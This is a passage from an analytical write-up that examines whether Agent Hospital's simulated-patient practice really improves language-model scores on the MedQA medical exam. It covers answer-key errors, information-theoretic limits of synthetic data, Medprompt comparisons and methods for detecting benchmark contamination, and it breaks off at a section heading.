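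Li and colleagues' score for Medprompt, a rival method, is lower than the published one. They ran Medprompt themselves with GPT-4 and got 89.47%, just below their own agent's 89.71%. *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine* (2024), which introduced Google's medical model Med-Gemini, lists Medprompt's published score with GPT-4 as 90.2%, which would put it about six questions ahead of the agent. The two Medprompt scores may come from different versions of GPT-4, so the difference between them doesn't show that Li and colleagues ran Medprompt badly. But it is larger than the three-question lead they report for their agent with that model.

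The gain also depends on which score is used for the base model, GPT-4o. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) reports 95.84% for GPT-5 on MedQA, 4.80 points above GPT-4o, so GPT-4o scored 91.04%, or 1,159 questions correct. Li and colleagues measured 1,123 when GPT-4o answered directly. If the higher figure is the right comparison, the gain from MedAgent-Zero shrinks from 51 questions to 15. Part of the difference between the two GPT-4o scores may come from the prompt or the model version. In Li and colleagues' own tests, instructing GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its score to 1,151.

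Li and colleagues report two scores for the agent running on GPT-4 with MedQA's training questions added to its memory. The main appendix table gives 91.20%, and a chart two pages later gives 90.50%, a difference of nine questions. This could be a misprint or a second run. If it is a second run, repeating the experiment can change the score by as much as the lead over Medprompt with GPT-4o.

### The case for a real effect of practice

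Chance and selection do not easily explain several of Li and colleagues' results. MedAgent-Zero beat Medprompt with all four base models, without MedQA's training questions in its memory. The published comparison of settings seems to have used only GPT-4o, so tuning probably contributed less to the leads of seven, three and ten questions with the other models.

They also removed parts of the memory to see what each contributed. With GPT-4o, solved cases alone gave 1,154 correct answers, rules alone gave 1,163, and both together gave 1,174. Adding the rules to the solved cases therefore gained 20 correct answers, a much better result for learning from mistakes than the gain of one or two in version 1.

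However, this comparison does not separate the effect of simulated patients from the effect of reading documents. In version 3, the solved cases come from both simulated patients and medical documents, and the procedure for checking rules also uses questions made from documents. Version 1 included an agent that had the document library but no rules from patients. Version 3 omits this agent, whose result would have been the most informative in the table.

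The improvement inside the simulation is too large to be plausibly explained by luck or selection. Li and colleagues tested the agents on 200 simulated patients in each of the 21 clinical departments, using patients the agents had not practised on. Average accuracy rose from 76.98% to 95.31% in diagnosis and from 66.14% to 98.76% in choosing a medical test. In version 1, GPT-3.5 started below 40% on tests, diagnoses and treatments, and reached at best 88%, 95.6% and 77.6% respectively.

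But the gains may partly consist of learning how the hospital labels its cases. In psychiatry, the agent's choice of test matched the stored answer 23.5% of the time before practice and 99.5% afterwards. The first figure surely understates what GPT-3.5 already knew about psychiatric examinations, so the agent had probably learned which tests are marked correct in this hospital. That wouldn't help on an outside exam, which could be one reason the gains on MedQA are so much smaller.

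The best evidence that practice carries over to the exam is the trend in version 3. As the respiratory agent treated up to 50,000 patients, its accuracy on MedQA's respiratory questions generally rose along with its accuracy in the simulation. Li and colleagues call these results preliminary, which seems right. They do not give the number of questions. If it was again about 72, a single answer would change the accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. Still, a rising trend across many checkpoints is less likely to occur by chance than one high score.

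A change in the base model could also affect the trend. Li and colleagues noticed that the respiratory agent began accumulating rules and errors at a slightly different rate after about 30,000 patients, and they suspect that an update to OpenAI's service was the cause. If the model changed at that point, later exam scores would reflect the new model as well as the extra practice. Retesting the base model without memory at each checkpoint would separate the two effects.

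### Little room left, and some wrong answers in the key

Practice on simulated patients adds fewer correct answers as the base model improves. In version 3, the gain over a direct answer is 204 questions with GPT-3.5, 147 with GPT-4, 51 with GPT-4o and 14 with o1-preview. Some decline is unavoidable, since o1-preview got only 63 questions wrong when answering directly. MedAgent-Zero corrected a net 22% of those errors, compared with 38% of GPT-3.5's.

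Newer models leave even less room for practice to raise scores. The best score for a practised agent in version 3 is 96.15%, with o1-preview. The full o1 model scores 96.52% without simulated patients in *MedQA* (2026), a public ranking by the model-testing company Vals AI, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview are within 0.2 points of that. Vals AI has since stopped running the test on new models because scores have stopped rising. *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026) reports MedQA scores between 92% and 99% for four recent systems. The same four scored between 63% and 77% on the text questions of MedXpertQA, a harder medical benchmark, so a practice scheme would have much more room to show an effect there.

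The answer key also limits what the highest scores mean. For *Capabilities of Gemini Models in Medicine*, at least three US physicians answered each MedQA test question and judged the published answer. Three-person committees drawn from these physicians voted unanimously that 3.8% of the questions lacked necessary information, such as a figure or a laboratory result, that another 2.9% probably had a wrong answer in the key, and that 0.7% had more than one right answer. Together, these make up about 94 of the 1,273 questions, roughly ten times the number by which MedAgent-Zero leads Medprompt with GPT-4o. Excluding questions by majority vote instead removed up to 20.9% of the exam.

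A practising physician found similar faults when reviewing sample questions for *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks. One MedQA question refers the candidate to "the summary above", but there is no summary.

Li and colleagues present one such question as a success for their agent. A 67-year-old man has become forgetful and unsteady over a year, has fallen several times and has a bruise on his left temple. The question refers to a CT scan of his head, but the text version of MedQA does not include the scan. The options are the blood thinner warfarin, vitamin E, a drug for movement disorders, and cognitive training, which is the correct answer according to the key. Medprompt and the agent using step-by-step reasoning both gave bleeding around the brain as the likely diagnosis and pointed out that surgery was not among the options.

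MedAgent-Zero chose cognitive training. It had retrieved a rule that such symptoms should suggest vascular dementia, a loss of mental function caused by poor blood supply to the brain, especially when an initial neurological examination is normal. This man's examination was abnormal, with weakness in his left leg and an abnormal reflex in his left foot. The rule led the agent to the answer marked correct, but a doctor seeing this patient would want to look at the scan first. This question counts as one that practice helped the agent answer.

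Faulty questions don't necessarily change which of two agents scores higher. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed 125 questions from their tests that a language model had flagged, every model's accuracy rose by two to three points and the ranking hardly changed. But a lead of nine questions is small enough to depend on which faulty questions each agent happened to answer in agreement with the answer key.

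Near the top of the scale, a higher score can mean more agreement with the answer key's mistakes. If the physicians' estimate of 2.9% is right, the key is wrong on about 37 questions. A system that scores 99% is marked wrong on only about 13 questions, so it would have to give the key's wrong answer on at least 24 of those 37. It might do this because it makes the same mistakes as the people who wrote the questions, or because it has seen the answer key.

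## Working out what practice on generated patients can teach

With GPT-4o, the practised agent in version 3 of Agent Hospital answered 51 more MedQA questions correctly than the base model. Even if that figure is exactly right, the simulated patients may not have taught the agent any medicine. The circularity argument for this view has three premises:

1. A generated patient depends only on the language model that wrote it, the reference text in that model's prompt, and random choices such as which disease the program picked.
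2. The correct diagnosis comes from the same place.
3. The doctor agent's lessons depend only on these patients, their stored diagnoses and what the agent's base model already knew.

If all three are true, the lessons cannot contain medical information that was missing from both the reference text and the language models involved. The logic is sound, but the premises do not hold for every simulated hospital. An agent can also improve without receiving new information.

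### The data processing inequality

The data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory, makes the argument precise. It uses mutual information, written I(A;B), which measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Mutual information is measured in bits, and one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely.

Let W stand for the facts about how diseases appear in real patients. Let X stand for everything that goes into the simulation, namely the reference text, the model that writes the patients and the doctor agent's base model. Let Y stand for everything that comes out, including the patients, the stored answers and the agent's rules. If the facts can affect Y only through X, then:

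W → X → Y, and therefore I(Y;W) ≤ I(X;W)

Processing a source cannot increase the information it contains about something else, whether the processing is random or a fixed calculation.

Suppose a certain rash is equally likely to point to disease A or disease B, and a textbook is right about such questions 80% of the time. Reading the textbook then provides 0.28 bits of information about which disease the rash points to. If a program writes 10,000 patients based on the textbook, an agent that treats them all can become almost certain which disease the textbook favours, but the chance that the textbook is right is still 80%. The agent could have learned which disease the rash actually points to by treating 10,000 real patients instead.

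The inequality's limit covers everything that went into the simulation, so the agent can still learn facts that its own base model lacked. It can also learn a great deal about the simulation itself, such as which test to order for a sore throat in this hospital.

The inequality also doesn't account for how hard information is to use. The number 8,633 determines its two prime factors, 89 and 97, but most people would need a while to find them. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) makes the same point about inference in general, that a longer search or a better representation can make more of a fixed body of information accessible without breaking any law.

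### Where new medical information can enter

The reference text may contain facts that the doctor agent's base model lacks, such as recommendations from a treatment guideline published after the model was trained. Practice on patients written from that guideline could teach the agent something new, but the agent could also learn it by reading the guideline directly.

Knowledge can also pass from one language model to another. In Liu and colleagues' OpenHospital, DeepSeek-v3.1 wrote the patients and a Qwen model played the doctors, so the doctors may have picked up medical facts from DeepSeek that Qwen lacked. There was less room for this in version 1 of Agent Hospital, because GPT-3.5 wrote both the patients and the rules.

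Human checking adds information from outside the models, though perhaps not much. A verdict of "plausible" or "implausible" carries at most one bit, and less if most records pass. If doctors checked 500 records and rejected 5% of them, their verdicts would carry about 143 bits, roughly as much as the answer key to a 72-question exam with four options per question. The doctors would contribute far more if they also wrote down what was wrong with each record.

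Real records, such as those behind the patients in AI Hospital and EvoPatient, are the clearest exception to the argument, because they can contradict both the textbook and the models.

### When the model that writes the patients is wrong

Suppose the model that writes the patients has learned that pneumonia always causes a fever. In reality, older people often have pneumonia without one and may simply seem confused. Whenever the program picks pneumonia, the model writes a patient with a fever. When the program picks dehydration, the model often writes a confused older patient without a fever. In this simulated hospital, such a patient therefore never has pneumonia.

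A doctor agent running on a better-informed model sees such a patient and orders a chest X-ray. The stored answer is a blood test, so the program marks the choice wrong. The agent writes a rule: IF an older patient is confused but has no fever, THEN order a blood test and not a chest X-ray. The rule then passes the retest.

Over the next 100 patients like this one, the agent's score for choosing tests rises from 0% to 100%. Suppose 100 similar people then come to a real clinic, and 20 of them have pneumonia. The agent would have X-rayed all 100 before practice, but now it X-rays none and probably misses most of the 20 cases.

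If the same model writes the patients and plays the doctor, there is no correction to notice. The agent orders the blood test on its first attempt, and the program stores the agent's reasoning as a solved case. Later prompts then include the false belief as a worked example.

A MedQA question about an older patient with pneumonia and no fever might reveal the problem, because the agent would probably get it wrong. But that is only one of 1,273 questions, and the exam can't reveal a misconception that is also in its answer key, because learning it raises the agent's score.

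### What AlphaGo Zero had that a simulated hospital lacks

Li and colleagues suggest that their approach could produce superhuman AI doctors, as AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go, because a virtual world can generate unlimited training data. AlphaGo Zero shows that a program can learn a great deal without outside data. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses its successor, AlphaZero, which starts with the rules of the game and a learning procedure, both of which take little space to write down. By the usual measures of information, AlphaZero gains almost nothing from training, even though it ends up with superhuman play and megabytes of learned parameters.

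Finzi and colleagues resolve this by considering a learner with limited computing power. A learner with unlimited computing power could work out perfect play from the rules, so the trained program would contain nothing new to it. A real learner cannot do that calculation, so the structure AlphaZero discovers is useful to it.

The comparison with medicine fails because the rules of Go determine which moves win. X therefore already contains all the information about W, and the program only needs computing time to extract it. A textbook and a language model don't determine how pneumonia appears in older people, so more simulated patients can help an agent extract what its sources contain but can't fill gaps in them.

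Practice at Go also corrects errors. If AlphaGo Zero overrates an opening, it loses games with it and learns to avoid it, whereas the agent in the pneumonia example has its mistake marked correct. AlphaGo Zero also plays against itself, so its opponent improves as it does, while Agent Hospital's patients stay at the same level. In version 3, the respiratory agent's diagnostic accuracy started at about 66%, rose quickly over the first 10,000 patients and then improved more slowly. An agent that was using up what a fixed source could teach it would show this pattern, but so would most learners.

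Some parts of medicine do resemble Go, in that a program can check the answer without using a language model. For example, doctors looking for certain causes of excess acid in the blood calculate the anion gap by subtracting chloride and bicarbonate from sodium. If sodium is 140, chloride 100 and bicarbonate 10, the gap is 30. Simulated practice could reliably teach such calculations, including ones that the base model often gets wrong.

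### Working backwards from findings to a disease

Practice could also improve diagnosis without adding new information. A language model may be good at writing findings for a known disease and worse at working out the disease from the findings, even though both tasks use much the same facts.

An experiment by Finzi and colleagues shows how much the direction can matter. They trained language models on records of chess games in two formats. One gave the moves and then the final position, which follows directly from them. The other gave the final position first, so the model had to predict the moves that led to it. The second task was harder, but with enough computing power the model learned more structure from the same games.

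Something similar may have happened in Agent Hospital's cardiology department. Li and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 correctly diagnosed rheumatic heart disease in 9% of cases before practice and 82% afterwards. The model could almost certainly describe the disease beforehand, so practice may have helped it recognise the disease from the findings. It may also have learned how the simulated hospital applies that diagnosis. The percentages match 1 and 9 correct answers out of 11, so the sample was probably small.

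Working backwards also requires knowing how common each disease is. By Bayes' rule:

P(disease | findings) ∝ P(findings | disease) × P(disease)

Suppose 90% of people with influenza have a fever but only 10% of people with a common cold do, and colds are 20 times as common. Among people with a fever and one of these illnesses, about 31% have influenza. If the two illnesses were equally common, the figure would be 90%. Version 1 of Agent Hospital spread its patients almost evenly over eight diseases, so an agent that learned from those patients would diagnose influenza far too often in a real clinic.

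It might still do well on the exam, because question writers do not choose diseases in proportion to how common they are. Li and colleagues point out that they can control the mix of patients, so they could use realistic proportions, but they would have to get these from outside data.

### Medprompt and the size of elicitation gains

Practice can also help by eliciting knowledge that the base model has but often fails to use. The rival method Medprompt gives an idea of how large this effect can be. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, designed it to improve GPT-4's exam answers without changing the model's parameters. It works as follows:

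1. GPT-4 answers the questions in MedQA's training set and writes out its reasoning.
2. The program keeps each question that GPT-4 answered correctly, along with the reasoning, and discards the rest.
3. For each exam question, a search program finds the five most similar stored questions and adds them to the prompt as worked examples.
4. GPT-4 answers the exam question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the most common answer wins.

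Medprompt closely resembles Agent Hospital's library of solved cases. Both keep the model's reasoning when its answer matches the stored one, and both use the same OpenAI model to search for similar texts. The main difference is that Medprompt's stored questions come from MedQA itself.

With five examples and no other help, GPT-4 scored 81.4% on MedQA. Medprompt raised this to 90.2%, a gain of about 112 questions. Nori and colleagues measured each component's contribution by adding the components one at a time. Self-written reasoning added 3.4 percentage points, or about 43 questions. Worked examples and voting with reordered options each added 2.2 points, or about 28 questions. They warn that these contributions depend on the order in which they added the components.

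Voting added 28 correct answers, even though asking the same model the same question again provides no medical information. That gain is about three times the nine-question margin by which Agent Hospital's agent beat Medprompt with GPT-4o.

The team also compared explanations written by GPT-4 with explanations that medical experts had written for an earlier system. With five fixed examples and no voting, GPT-4 scored 86.9% with its own explanations and 83.8% with the experts'. Nori and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's explanations may suit it better because they are longer and more detailed. So text written by the model can help it more than text written by experts, even though the experts are a more independent source.

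Medprompt also worked outside medicine. It improved on GPT-4's unaided score by an average of 7.3 points on eight other sets of exam questions, two in nursing and six in subjects such as law, accounting and electrical engineering. The average gain on the medical benchmarks was similar, at 7.1 points, so the method probably does not work mainly by teaching medicine.

However, Medprompt's gain on MedQA does not come purely from drawing out what the model already knew, because people supplied the answers to MedQA's training questions, and the circularity argument excludes that kind of outside information. A retrieved example may also closely match the exam question. The published figures do not separate the benefit of such matches from the general benefit of seeing worked examples.

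Agent Hospital's hybrid variant gives a rough idea of how much MedQA's training questions help. When Li and colleagues added them to the agent's memory, GPT-3.5 answered 32 more exam questions correctly and GPT-4o seven more. GPT-4 gained 19 or 10, depending on which of its two published scores is right, and o1-preview gained none. Stronger models may already have the information in the training questions, or they may need less help to use what they have.

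*From Medprompt to o1* (Nori, Usuyama and colleagues, 2024) gives more direct evidence that stronger models need less help. OpenAI trained o1-preview to reason at length before answering, and it scored 96.0% on MedQA without any examples. Adding five examples lowered its average score over three runs. A score of 96.0% is about 1,222 correct answers, only two fewer than Agent Hospital's agent got with o1-preview after practice. Li and colleagues report a lower score for the unaided model, so they find a gain of 14 correct answers.

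### Whether models gain ability from their own output

Agent Hospital's base model stays the same throughout, and Li and colleagues list this as a limitation. An obvious next step would be to train the model on its own solved cases. This could give it new abilities or only make it use its existing ones more reliably.

Voting can make a model more reliable without any new information. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 40%. A majority vote over five attempts is right 68% of the time. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers its accuracy to 32%. Training a model on its own most common answers would probably have a similar effect, making it more accurate on questions it usually gets right and less accurate on those it usually gets wrong.

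Finzi and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that generated data can teach something new. They started with random rows of 64 cells, each on or off, and applied a simple rule 48 times to every row. They then trained language models to predict the final row from the first, using 100 million tokens of data for each of three rules. The model learned the patterns from one rule almost immediately and never learned to predict the results of another. With the third, it kept improving as training continued, so it was finding structure that is not obvious from the short rule.

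This supports the use of synthetic data, but the rows came from an exact rule and contained no errors, whereas a simulated patient comes from a model's imperfect picture of a disease. Finzi and colleagues also caution that their measure of learned structure does not guarantee better performance on any particular task.

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* is more sceptical of self-improvement, arguing that a fixed computation cannot produce information about an external mechanism from nothing. But both papers accept that computation can make existing information easier to use. The sceptical point matters more for medicine, because the way a disease affects real patients is an external mechanism.

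Results from simulated hospitals do not settle the question. Liu and colleagues found that over 22 batches of practice, the precision of OpenHospital's doctor agents in ordering tests rose from 45.05% to 61.31% and their diagnostic accuracy from 48.11% to 57.34%. Agreement with the stored treatment plans rose only from 58.49% to 61.52%. The agents also used less computation as they practised, which suggests they had learned to work more efficiently. But the largest gain was in choosing tests, where an agent can benefit most from learning what a particular hospital expects.

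*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) lists Agent Hospital among medical systems that improve through experience. This fairly describes how the system works but doesn't establish what the agent learned. Zhu and colleagues more cautiously call self-evolution in clinical systems an aspiration, not a solved problem, and the evidence so far fits their view. Reading and elicitation could explain most of the published exam gains. New ability is most plausible where something other than a language model can check the answer.

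Letting the original model attempt each question many times can help distinguish new ability from better reliability. If the right answer appears among its attempts, practice may only have made that answer more frequent. This works poorly with MedQA's four options, because random guessing has a 94% chance of finding the right answer at least once in ten tries. Removing the answer options would make the test better.

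### What each channel would leave in the exam results

Several of these channels can operate at once, and the total score does not show how much each contributes. However, they should affect different questions and different models.

| Channel | What it could add | Likely trace in the exam results |
|---|---|---|
| Reference text | Facts that the base model lacks | Gains on topics in the text; reading it without treating patients helps about as much |
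| A stronger model writing the patients | That model's medical knowledge | The gain shrinks when the same model writes the patients and plays the doctor |
| Human checks and real records | Corrections to the models and textbooks | Gains on questions that the patient-writing model gets wrong |
| Working backwards from findings | Better use of known facts in diagnosis | Gains on diagnostic questions about the practised diseases, including without answer options |
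| Elicitation | More reliable use of existing knowledge | Gains across many topics, including unpractised ones; smaller gains with stronger models |
| Exam training questions and near-duplicates | Answers to particular kinds of exam question | Gains mainly on questions with a close match in memory |
| The simulated hospital's conventions | Knowledge of how the hospital marks its cases | Large gains in the simulation and little change on the exam |
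| False beliefs in the patient-writing model | Errors that the agent learns as facts | Losses on the affected questions, or gains where the answer key has the same error |

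## Testing whether the model had already seen the exam questions

MedQA's questions are on public websites, so most base models were probably trained on some of them. It is harder to tell whether this changed any of the models' answers. A model may have been trained on a question without its answer, or on both without retaining either.

Researchers have worried since the first high scores that models had already seen the exam questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal note that the team that tested GPT-4 on medical exams in 2023 also checked whether it had memorised questions.

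### Searching the training data

The most direct test is to search a model's training data for the exam questions, usually by looking for long runs of identical words. This requires access to the data, which a few developers publish but most commercial ones do not.

A search for identical words misses reworded or translated questions, so *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) argues for measuring near-duplicate overlap as well. The search can also find meaningless matches, because exam questions share stock phrases. When Nananukul and Kejriwal compared about 30,900 exam questions written by models with the originals, fifteen shared a run of at least 13 words. Pairing the same texts with random other questions still produced three such runs. A count of matches is therefore hard to interpret without the number expected by chance.

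Some teams search the public web for the questions instead. Ranjbar Kalahroodi, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *PersianMedQA*, looked up fewer than 50 of their 20,785 Iranian exam questions and found hardly any exact matches. Even if a sample of 50 had produced no matches, about 6% of the questions could still have been online. For MedQA, such a search would only confirm that the questions are online.

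### Testing what the model can reproduce

In a completion test, the model receives the first half of a question and writes the rest. Nananukul and Kejriwal gave twelve models the first halves of 180 questions, 70 of them from MedQA. One prompt named the benchmark and asked for the exact continuation, while the other described the text only as a medical exam question. Naming the benchmark should help a model complete the questions if it has stored them word for word.

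Including the name made almost no difference. On a scale where 100 means identical text, the continuations scored 22.4 on average with the name and 22.3 without it. Near-verbatim continuations appeared 10 times in 2,160 attempts with the name and 4 times without it, a difference that would arise by chance about 18% of the time.

A completion test needs only the model's text output, so it works on commercial models. But it detects only word-for-word memory. A model could fail to complete the question about the man back from Cancún and still have learned the answer, chlamydia, from the web page where the question appeared.

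Another test hides one of the wrong answer options and asks the model to supply it. In an earlier study that Nananukul and Kejriwal cite, GPT-4 supplied the exact missing option 57% of the time on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects. A correct guess is stronger evidence when the option is hard to predict. In the Cancún question, a model could easily guess the bacterium that causes syphilis, because the patient had unprotected sex. Lupus is an odd option for a man with pain on urination, so a model that supplied it would probably have seen the question.

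The Data Contamination Quiz shows a model the original question among reworded versions and asks it to pick the original. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues, 2026) used the quiz on Polish specialist exams, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro writing the reworded versions. The quiz estimates contamination as a range for each model. The low end is corrected for bias in how the model picks, and the high end is the model's best raw score. On text-only questions, the range was 17% to 23% for GPT-5.4-nano and 0% to 17% for Gemma-4-31B.

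Pokrywka and colleagues consider this negligible. If the quiz offered four or five versions of each question, guessing would score 20% to 25%, which supports their reading. They caution that the quiz normally names the benchmark, but their new collection had no established name. The quiz can also overestimate contamination, because a model might recognise the original as the only version that a language model did not write.

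*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) adds that the quiz detects only whether a model has seen the questions, and that the answers to these Polish exams are much harder to find. The second point is less reassuring for MedQA, because exam-preparation websites usually publish questions to teach the answers.

### Comparing questions from before and after the training cutoff

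A model's training cutoff is the date its training data ends. If the model does better on questions published before that date than on later ones, the earlier questions may have been in its training data. *Test of Time* (2025) applied this widely used test to eight models, using mathematics and physics questions from a 26-month period, and found no drop in performance after the cutoff.

Ranjbar Kalahroodi and colleagues found no drop in medicine either. Their models were about as accurate on the 2023 and 2024 Iranian exams, which came after most of the models' cutoffs, as on earlier ones. Accuracy did fall on the 2020 and 2021 exams, and the team suggests that examiners set harder questions during the pandemic because students had more time to study. Such changes in difficulty could hide a contamination effect as easily as they could be mistaken for one.

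By contrast, *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) found that models were 5 to 26 percentage points more accurate on forecasting questions when the outcome had become known before their training cutoff. Training data usually doesn't contain the results of later events, but it often includes older textbooks with enough information to answer a new exam question about pneumonia. Having seen the exam question itself therefore helps less.

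There are also few questions from after the newest models' training cutoffs. In *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, fourteen of fifteen models did at least as well on material from after their cutoff as on earlier material, but only three questions came from after GPT-5.4's cutoff.

MedQA came out in 2020, before developers trained the models that now pass it, so it has no questions written after their training to use for comparison. An auditor could compare models from before and after its release, but the older models are far weaker for reasons besides not having seen the questions. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) describes the same difficulty across eleven benchmarks and twelve models. For nine of the benchmarks, every model had a training cutoff late enough that it could have seen the questions.

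Newer questions may partly solve this problem for older agents. The MedBullets benchmark contains questions that one of MedQA's three source websites has posted since April 2022. If the version of GPT-3.5 in Agent Hospital had an earlier training cutoff, Li and colleagues could test the practised agent on questions that its base model cannot have seen. The fourteen models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested all scored 5.5 to 16.2 points lower on MedBullets than on MedQA. That gap is poor evidence of contamination, because those models are recent enough to have seen both sets and the MedBullets questions may be harder.

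### Error rates of the statistical tests

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and it tends to assign higher probabilities to text from its training data. Several tests use these probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. One checks whether a model assigns a higher probability to a benchmark in its published order than in a shuffled order, as it might if it had trained on the original file. That test could miss MedQA questions if the training data included them from the source websites, in a different order.

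*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) checked three other methods on 25 models, mostly in cases where the training data was known. Only 201 of the 335 results (60%) were correct, and some of the rest were inconclusive.

The first method, LLM Dataset Inference, works as follows:

1. The auditor chooses a suspect set of texts and a reference set that the model has certainly not seen.
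2. A program measures how predictable the model finds each text, in several ways, and learns to combine these measurements into one score.
3. A statistical test on further texts checks whether the suspect set scores higher than the reference set.

The two sets must otherwise be alike, or the test may detect a difference in style or difficulty. Zarzecki and colleagues applied the test to three sizes of OLMo 2, a model with published training data. For all three, it wrongly indicated that the model had been trained on two benchmarks, MMLU and DROP.

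The method had the opposite problem on MedQA. Zarzecki and colleagues applied it to seven medical models fine-tuned on public medical question sets, and it failed to detect MedQA's training questions in any of them. It correctly found that none had trained on the test questions. But a method that always gave a negative result would have produced the same results, so a negative result is almost no evidence that a model hasn't seen MedQA questions.

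Suitable reference texts are also hard to find. In *MedFact*, He, Huang and colleagues (2025) obtained 27,116 medical texts that a commercial partner had never released. An auditor of MedQA would need unpublished exam questions in the same style.

The second method, Post-Hoc Dataset Inference, has a language model write the reference texts. With a benchmark-sized collection, these texts were easy to tell from real ones, and the method got 12 of 32 results right. With far more text to learn from, it got 23 right.

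The third, CoDeC, places another example from the same benchmark in the prompt and measures how often this lowers the model's confidence. An example should help a model that is new to the material but make little difference to one that already knows it. When Zarzecki and colleagues tried it on parts of a large public text collection, it flagged both the training and test portions. They recommend it only for rough comparisons between models, and conclude that published training data remains the most reliable evidence.

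### Rebuilding a question from its answer choices

Nananukul and Kejriwal also tried hiding the whole question. They tested fourteen models from six developers on 3,076 questions, made up of MedQA's full test set, 1,000 questions from Indian entrance exams, 500 about research abstracts and 303 from MedBullets. Their memory analyses cover twelve of the models and 2,576 of the questions, leaving out the ones about abstracts, whose answers are always yes, no or maybe.

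Each model saw only the four answer choices and had to write the question they belonged to. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether the new question tested the same knowledge as the original. The two best models, Qwen 3.7 Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna, succeeded on 26.8% and 25.9% of the questions, and the weakest, Llama 3.1 8B, on 9.3%.

The models also scored higher on the questions they could rebuild. With the choices visible, they averaged 88.4% on those questions and 81.0% on the others, a gap of 7.4 percentage points. With the choices hidden, they averaged 62.9% and 48.4%, a gap of 14.5 points. The gap was smaller with the choices visible partly because those scores were already close to the maximum.

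Nananukul and Kejriwal still conclude that familiarity raises scores only slightly, mainly because accuracy stayed high on the questions that models couldn't rebuild. Qwen 3.7 Plus correctly answered 94.0% of the questions it could rebuild and 88.0% of the rest, for 89.6% overall. If it had done no better on the questions it could rebuild than on the others, its overall accuracy would have been only 1.6 points lower.

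Rebuilding a question doesn't necessarily require memory either. A model given chlamydia, lupus, tuberculosis and the bacterium that causes syphilis as answer choices could reasonably write a question about a young man with pain on urination. Nananukul and Kejriwal had another language model inspect 120 successful reconstructions in two independent runs. In both runs, it classified 107 as inferable from the choices and ordinary textbook knowledge, and found no distinctive detail copied from an original. This check is fairly weak, because the prompt for the reconstructions called for short questions without invented patient details.

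Easier questions may also be easier to rebuild. To control for this, Nananukul and Kejriwal compared different models on the same question. Models that could rebuild a question were hardly more likely to answer it correctly than models that couldn't, with an odds ratio of 1.07, where 1 means no difference. This is good evidence that difficulty explains much of the 7.4-point gap. But if all twelve models had trained on the same web pages, comparing them would reveal little about how those pages affected their answers.

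The study does not report how often models can rebuild questions they could not have seen. If they could also rebuild a quarter of newly written questions, the 26.8% would not indicate memory, but if they could rebuild only 5%, most of it probably would. A failed reconstruction also doesn't show that a question was new to the model, since a model can recognise a question that it cannot reproduce.

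### Hiding the answer choices

When Nananukul and Kejriwal hid the answer choices and had the models answer in their own words, mean accuracy on the 2,576 questions fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Every model lost at least 23 points. The two medical models, MedGemma 4B and 27B, lost the most, 40.0 and 37.6 points respectively. On MedQA alone, GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 94.7% to 76.5%.

Blind guessing explains only a small part of this drop. A model that knew 76.4% of the answers and guessed among four options on the rest would score 82.3%, about 6 points higher. If it could always rule out two options before guessing, it would need to know only 64.6% of the answers to reach the same score. The options can also reveal the answer. Pokrywka and colleagues found that models shown five options and no question scored above the 20% expected from guessing.

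Some of the drop may come from the questions or the marking. Without answer options, "What is the best next step?" can have several reasonable answers, but the judge accepts only the one in the key. Nananukul and Kejriwal hired a veterinarian to review 50 of the judge's verdicts. The veterinarian agreed with 49 and rated the other borderline, so marking errors probably explain little of the drop.

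A large drop in accuracy when the answer options are hidden is evidence against models getting most of their marks by recalling complete answers. A model that had memorised "chlamydia" as the answer to the Cancún question could still write it without seeing the options. The drop fits better with elimination, or with a vaguer familiarity that helps a model recognise the right option, so it is not in itself a sign of contamination.

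Hiding the answer choices would also leave more room to measure a gain from practice, since GPT-5.6 Luna missed about 299 MedQA questions without them and only 68 with them. Reporting scores with and without the choices, before and after practice, would show whether an agent had become better at producing diagnoses or only at choosing between them.

### Answers found through live web search

An agent that searches the web and reads pages before answering can find exam answers during the test itself. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguished three kinds of exposure: a search result from a website likely to hold the benchmark, a page containing the question or its source, and a page with both the question and the correct answer.

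The main agent, Tongyi Deep Research, scored 89.00% on MedQA without web search and 91.28% with it, a gain of 29 correct answers. On 34 questions, it opened a page that revealed the answer, and it got 33 of those right. At its usual accuracy without search, it would have got about 30 of them right anyway. Leaked answers may therefore explain only about three of the 29, though the number would be higher if the agent tended to find leaks on questions it had trouble with.

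The agent scored lower on questions where its search results included a suspicious website (88.03%) than on the others (92.78%), perhaps because it searched longer when a question was hard. An audit that only counts such websites could therefore badly misjudge their effect on the score.

Wang and colleagues used a language model to detect leaked answers. On MedQA, human reviewers confirmed about 95% of the cases it flagged. On a version of MedBullets, where reviewers also looked for leaks it had missed, the model found 83% of them.

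Leaks were much more common with Google's Gemini Deep Research, which opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of the first 100 MedQA questions. But search raised its score only from 97% to 99%, since it could already answer nearly all the questions without searching.

If a practised agent has web access and the comparison agent does not, any exam answers the practised agent finds online add to its measured gain. In Agent Hospital's published method, the agent searches only its own stored texts, so this problem doesn't seem to affect that study. For other systems, a reader should check that both agents had the same access and that the team kept a record of the pages the agents opened.

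### How contamination affects the gain

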